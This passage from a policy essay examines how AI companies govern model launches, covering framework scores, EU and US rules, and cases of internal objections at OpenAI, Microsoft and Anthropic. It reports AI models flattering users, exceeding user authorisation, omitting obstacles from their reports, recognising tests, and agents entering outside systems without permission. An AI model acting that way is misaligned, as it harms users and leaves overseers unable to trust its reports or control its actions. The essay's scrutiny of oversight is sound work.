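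Governance scores ranged from 7 per cent for Cohere to 49 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 20 per cent. The table shows the overall governance score and the scores on five of the criteria, in per cent, for the companies discussed above.

| | Governance overall | Launch procedure | Risk officer | Ability to challenge management | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
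| Anthropic | 49 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| G42 | 38 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 10 or less | 25 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 75 | 25 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 50 |
| xAI | 16 | 10 | 0 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 |
| Meta | 15 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 10 or less | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 50 or more | 0 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 |

Most companies describe how they decide on a launch much better than who can challenge the decision, and even a detailed procedure can involve only people who want the launch. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent for their launch procedures, but eight scored zero for a risk officer and seven scored 10 per cent or less for the ability to challenge management.

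The scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good private practices but a vague framework would score badly, and that one could score well for promises it did not keep. They gave Meta 21 per cent overall and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also looks at other evidence, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's second place on governance.

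Even as a measure of written commitments, the scores barely reflect independence. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, although the chief executive appoints the members and can decide without them. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for an officer whose job has no stated protection. Anthropic's scores are also based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and so do not cover the 2026 rewrite.

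A company that copied the best existing commitment on each governance criterion would score 75 per cent, a figure Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. This is well above any real company's score. Such a company might combine Anthropic's officer, G42's management committee, OpenAI's board committee and Microsoft's internal audit. The companies with the lowest scores could therefore improve a great deal by copying existing commitments, though a borrowed rule may not work as well in a different company.

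### The European code of practice

The EU code comes closest to requiring an AI officer, because the three-lines template in its *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a monitoring executive with no responsibility for research or product development. Following the template satisfies the code's commitment, but a company may also satisfy it in another way.

Anthropic has signed the code. If its Responsible Scaling Officer held the monitoring role while also serving as chief science officer, the arrangement would not fit the template. Anthropic may have given the monitoring role to someone else, or may argue that its board and trust provide enough independence.

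Under the code, the people responsible for managing risk should also have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and the company's management body should oversee how they get them. But "appropriate" doesn't specify an amount, just as "adequate" doesn't in the American sentencing guidelines, so a management body that wants a quick launch could approve a small budget.

A signatory to the code promises not to release a model unless it has found the risks acceptable. That duty falls on the company, and the code gives no individual a veto. It also gives the monitoring executive no explicit right to meet directors alone, and it doesn't require the board's consent to dismiss that executive. It treats suitable incentives and sufficient independence for risk staff as signs of a healthy culture, which should at least make it harder to justify paying a reviewer for launching on time.

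Companies can decline to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta declined in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, and they have to show in some other way that they do.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to launch a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that implement these processes. The law does not require an AI officer, a veto or a budget for tests. But if a company writes in its framework that no model may launch without the officer's approval, launching one without it could break the law.

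The penalty is probably too small to change many decisions by itself. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1m for each violation of its framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the earlier example, launching at once cost the company $0.5m and waiting four weeks cost it $4.1m. Even if a $1m fine were certain, launching at once would cost only $1.5m. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent.

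The law may also discourage companies from making detailed promises, because a company cannot violate a commitment it has not made. This may be one reason OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives its advisory group a smaller role than the Preparedness Framework does. A legal minimum for the officer's powers would remove this incentive for the powers it covered.

SB 53 gives an AI officer more help as a whistleblower. It protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which fits the officer's job well. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. But an officer who thinks a test was too short might not have evidence of a danger that serious,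 and a quarterly report could reach the board long after the launch.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

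None of these main duties requires a company to put a particular employee in charge of a launch, fund that person's tests or give them access to the board. The Illinois audits could still strengthen an officer's position if a company's framework requires the officer's approval, because an auditor can compare the dates of approvals and launches and ask what happened to refusals. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

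### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

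An internal safety team could do an AI officer's job, but the commitment to form one does not give it a veto, a protected budget or access to the board. Most of these companies already employ people who work on safety, so they might meet the December deadline by relabeling an existing team. An outside auditor could expose this relabeling only if the standards specified what the team must be able to do.

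The January standards therefore matter more. They could require that a named person approve each launch and that the board consent before the company dismisses that person. But the companies have to form their teams a month before the standards are due, and they may resist changing reporting lines they have just chosen.

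## What happened when AI launches were questioned from inside

A written policy shows what a reviewer may do, but not whether the company listens when somebody objects. Six cases from late 2022 to November 2026, involving OpenAI, its partner Microsoft, and Anthropic, give some idea.

Three of the cases came up in the Musk v. Altman trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning their charitable mission. The jury sided with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The witnesses testified under oath, but each side called people who helped its case, and the verdict did not settle whether all their testimony was true.

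### A test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed new models before release, had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, criticised the episode at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Although she did not think this model was a huge risk, she worried about the precedent because OpenAI would need safety processes that people reliably followed once its models became more powerful.

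It is unclear whether anyone objected before the test began. The panel was supposed to review models first, but Microsoft had the model and went ahead. Microsoft initially denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) reported the denial in the New York Times, the company said it had checked again and found that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, without the panel's prior review.

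TechCrunch describes the test as one of the red flags that led the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit to dismiss Altman a year later, in November 2023. Staff and Microsoft sided with Altman, the board brought him back within days, and the directors who had opposed him stepped down.

The panel therefore had formal authority but no means of enforcing it. A release system that waits for the reviewer's approval would not have helped, because Microsoft already had a copy of the model. OpenAI would have needed a contract requiring Microsoft to wait for the same approval before launching. A lack of funding does not seem to have been the problem, but the board was poorly informed. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that the board had little confidence that it could make informed decisions based on what it was told.

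### A disputed exemption

The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the panel had to review the model at all. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department saw no need for a review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she said no when asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth. She had compared his account with that of Jason Kwon, then general counsel, according to the fact-checking site Lenz's summary of a Reuters report.

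Murati worked on the product side and had no formal veto as a reviewer, but she was senior enough to question the chief executive's account and check it with the company's top lawyer. Tokenfeed, a news digest and a weaker source than the court reports, says she made sure the model went through the panel anyway.

Altman testified six days after the court played Murati's testimony, and he rebutted criticism of his leadership (Fortune, 2026). Under cross-examination he said he believed he was trustworthy. When asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Neither answer addressed the exemption. Lenz points out that Murati's testimony is not a court finding that Altman lied, and that Altman may have misunderstood what the lawyers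 had said. Murati is also not a neutral witness, since she runs another AI company and testified that Altman had undermined her, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

Murati clearly had access to the board, one of the three conditions. She was among the people who complained to the board about Altman's management before he was dismissed. She also had considerable informal authority, and the dispute did not depend on a test budget. A junior reviewer who heard the same claim from the chief executive might well have accepted it.

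A company can easily prevent this kind of dispute. If the head of product at the bookkeeping company says the lawyer has exempted an update from review, the exemption should count only once the lawyer has confirmed it in writing to the AI officer. That would take the lawyer five minutes and protect an honest executive who had misheard.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users. The update is the clearest example of a company launching despite its reviewers' doubts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the details. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honest or useful answers.

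Before an update went out, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and separate safety tests. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which they called "vibe checks". The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The automated tests looked good and the users in the A/B test liked the model, but some of the experienced staff said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy.

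OpenAI's testers could only advise. Some safety tests could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI tracked other misbehaviour, such as deception, mainly to measure progress. When the testers' impressions conflicted with the figures, the company followed the figures. It has not said who made that decision.

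The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The new version had flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health and called the launch "the wrong call".

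OpenAI had good reason to take the testers seriously, because their judgement did not depend on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had introduced those ratings as an extra reward in training, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings. A model that learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up would tend to do well in the A/B test too. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

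OpenAI concluded that no launch is really small and promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each one. It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

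These are sensible changes, but OpenAI did not say who would have the power to block a launch. Testers will nearly always dislike something, so somebody has to decide which of their impressions matter. A workable rule would delay the launch a few days if two testers independently reported the same unease, while somebody wrote a test for it. That would be a suspensive veto, and it might have been enough in this case.

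None of the three conditions was clearly met. The testers had no authority to withhold the update and no suitable test to support their impression. There is no public sign that their doubts reached the board.

### Two formal delays

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so its objections carry much more weight than a tester's. Its chair, Zico Kolter, described two formal delays in court in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, he said there had been no pushback when the committee used its powers. The public does not know whether the committee or someone else first raised the concerns behind the delays, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or what changed in the meantime.

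The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays the executives would have accepted anyway. The two delays are also hard to interpret without knowing how many launches the committee reviewed. It delayed one in five if it reviewed ten, but one in 20 if it reviewed 40.

The committee had both authority and access to the board, since it is a committee of the nonprofit's board. Its resources are less certain. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge. The committee can presumably draw on what they know, but directors may not hear about a problem that those staff consider minor.

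OpenAI had warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. On 27 June, its responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. A veto would not have helped at that point unless someone had thought the test should be stopped.

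### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers at the company had raised concerns about the model, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain cited two tests on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults together are worse than either alone. If the bookkeeping agent pays an invoice nobody approved, the customer can still recover if the agent reports the payment. An agent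 that also leaves the payment out of its report could keep making unapproved payments for months.

It is not publicly known who made the decision or what power the researchers had. Jain may have refused to approve the model. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against it and Altman agreed, or the Safety and Security Committee may have requested another delay. Altman may have decided before anyone had to refuse. Only some of these possibilities would show that a reviewer can stop a launch the chief executive wants. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said people need a way to find out how companies make such choices.

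Circumstances made it both easier and harder to hold the model back. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and technology executives were due at the White House the next day, so a launch would have looked reckless. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was also the next day, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt but thinks investors' poor reaction to safety worries makes this less likely.

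OpenAI kept the underlying model and continued to work on its faults. On 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety report for the next Astra model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the report's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

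That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model's fault may be much milder, and a company could reasonably accept a small decline on one measure. But without comparable scores for the withheld model, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or relaxed its standard. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it does in use, so equal scores may hide worse behaviour.

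Comparison with the previous model is also a weak standard if that model has faults. On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would debate whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. His comparison is fair, except that OpenAI set its own standard, while carmakers have an agreed one for brakes.

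The company had at least some means to test, one of the three conditions, because somebody found the faults before the planned launch. Too little information is public to judge the other two, the reviewers' authority and their access to the board.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. The delay affects training rather than a launch, but it is relevant because a company may begin using a model internally soon after training it.

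Amodei said that no incident had led to the decision. It is not publicly known whether the Responsible Scaling Officer or anyone else had asked for it, or what would have happened if Amodei had disagreed. Smaller experiments continue during the six-week delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's ‘We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2’* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The work Anthropic does during the six weeks may matter more than the postponement.

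The case is weak evidence about all three conditions, because a delay that the chief executive supports does not need a veto, a protected budget or a private line to the board. Another measure in the same announcement may be a more useful precedent. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If reviewers can test the model during those two weeks, they will have guaranteed time to do so before an important internal use, which reviewers elsewhere often lack.

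### What staff told researchers

Well-known cases mostly involve senior people or famous products. Two interview studies from 2023 cover more ordinary objections, though both predate most current safety frameworks.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. They found that what companies did often had little connection to their stated policies. Product launches took priority over ethics. Companies rewarded progress on measurable goals, and ethical problems were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees relied on to learn about products and persuade colleagues. Raising a problem was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

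These findings fit the case for the three conditions quite well. An employee who has to persuade each product team personally loses most of their influence when the team changes, while a right to withhold sign-off would survive a reorganisation. The difficulty of measuring ethics is similar to the problem of the GPT-4o testers, who had an impression to set against the other side's figures.

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers more generally about their ethical concerns. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an industry should exist at all. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them, partly because of insecurity in their own lives and their employers' incentives. Widder and colleagues concluded that training people to notice ethical problems is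 not enough if they lack the power to act.

People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to researchers, so neither study can show how often companies ignore objections. Most of the engineers had no formal role in approving a launch, and an AI officer with a veto might have had more success. But some of the same problems appeared in later testimony. Campbell told the court that OpenAI had become more focused on products, and that she left after the company disbanded her team. Kolter said other teams had taken over some of the disbanded teams' research.

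### Cases that nobody hears about

The known cases are a biased sample of the times somebody questioned a launch, because what outsiders learn depends on whether the company held the product back and whether the objector was right.

| | Company holds the product back | Company launches |
|---|---|---|
| The product was dangerous | No accident happens, so there is usually nothing to report | People may notice the harm, but may never learn that somebody had objected |
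| The product was safe enough | Customers may notice a delay, but nobody can tell it was needless | Nothing goes wrong and people forget the objection |

An officer who persuades the head of product to fix an agent before it is announced leaves no public trace, and neither does one who decides that objecting isn't worth the trouble. The known cases therefore leave out successes that would make companies look better and failures that would make them look worse.

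The public learned of Kolter's two delays largely by chance. In November 2025, he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. Six months later, he disclosed the two delays in court. Without Musk's lawsuit, the public might still not know about either delay, or about Murati's account of the exemption.

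The public record can make AI companies appear to ignore most internal objections to launches even when they accept most of them. Suppose, for example, that staff seriously object to 100 launches, and the companies hold back 80 and go ahead with 20. If the public hears about one in 20 of the launches held back and one in four of those that went ahead, it learns of four successful objections and five failed ones.

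Suppose companies start to announce their delays because politicians and customers want them to look careful. If the public hears about one in four delays instead of one in 20, it learns of 20 successes instead of four, and the same five failures. The publicly known success rate rises from 44 to 80 per cent, even though nothing has changed inside the companies.

Of the six cases, the earliest three mostly concern reviews that people avoided, disputed or overruled, while the later three are delays. OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o update may have contributed to this change, since it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a kind of misreporting that it had not previously treated as a reason to block a launch. But by September 2026 AI companies also had more reason to publicise a delay, and six cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

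A company could reduce the selection problem by publishing each year how many launches its officer reviewed, and how many the officer approved, approved with conditions, delayed or refused. It could also publish the number of overrides and the average delay. None of these figures would reveal a trade secret. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for a similar account of when and how its committee used its powers. The figures would still miss objections that nobody dared to raise, so the company would also need to survey its reviewers anonymously.

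### Whether a company should decide alone

Some critics think it matters little who decides inside a company. Jackson credits OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that no private company should make that decision, because a company earns money by having the best model on the market, and if it holds back, its competitors may not. Jackson also says that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its models and apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson therefore wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

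McCauley drew a similar conclusion from her time on OpenAI's board. According to TechCrunch, she told the court that it is "very suboptimal" for one chief executive to make these decisions when the public good is at stake, and called for stronger regulation.

The argument for a government rule is strong where most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, because even careful managers may then launch too early. An independent officer can oppose an early launch, but the company still pays the officer. A government rule would also apply to every competitor, so a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one by waiting.

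The counterargument is that a government would still need the company's own reviewers to do this. OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and a regulator would probably have needed their test results or a large testing staff of its own. Regulators can also be slow, give in to political pressure or come to serve the companies they oversee. Barez, who supports independent oversight, warns of this last danger.

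A regulator would have difficulty reviewing frequent updates quickly enough. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If a regulator had taken 60 days to review each one, the updates would have been delayed by a total of 300 days, and some of them may have fixed faults. A regulator would have to concentrate on the most dangerous models and leave most updates to the company. It would probably have left the April 2025 update to OpenAI, which had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

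Outside approval and an internal officer therefore work better together. European medicines law already combines a regulator with a Qualified Person. A regulator could also make the officer harder to ignore by requiring the company to report every override before launch. The chief executive would then have to explain the decision to someone who does not work for them.
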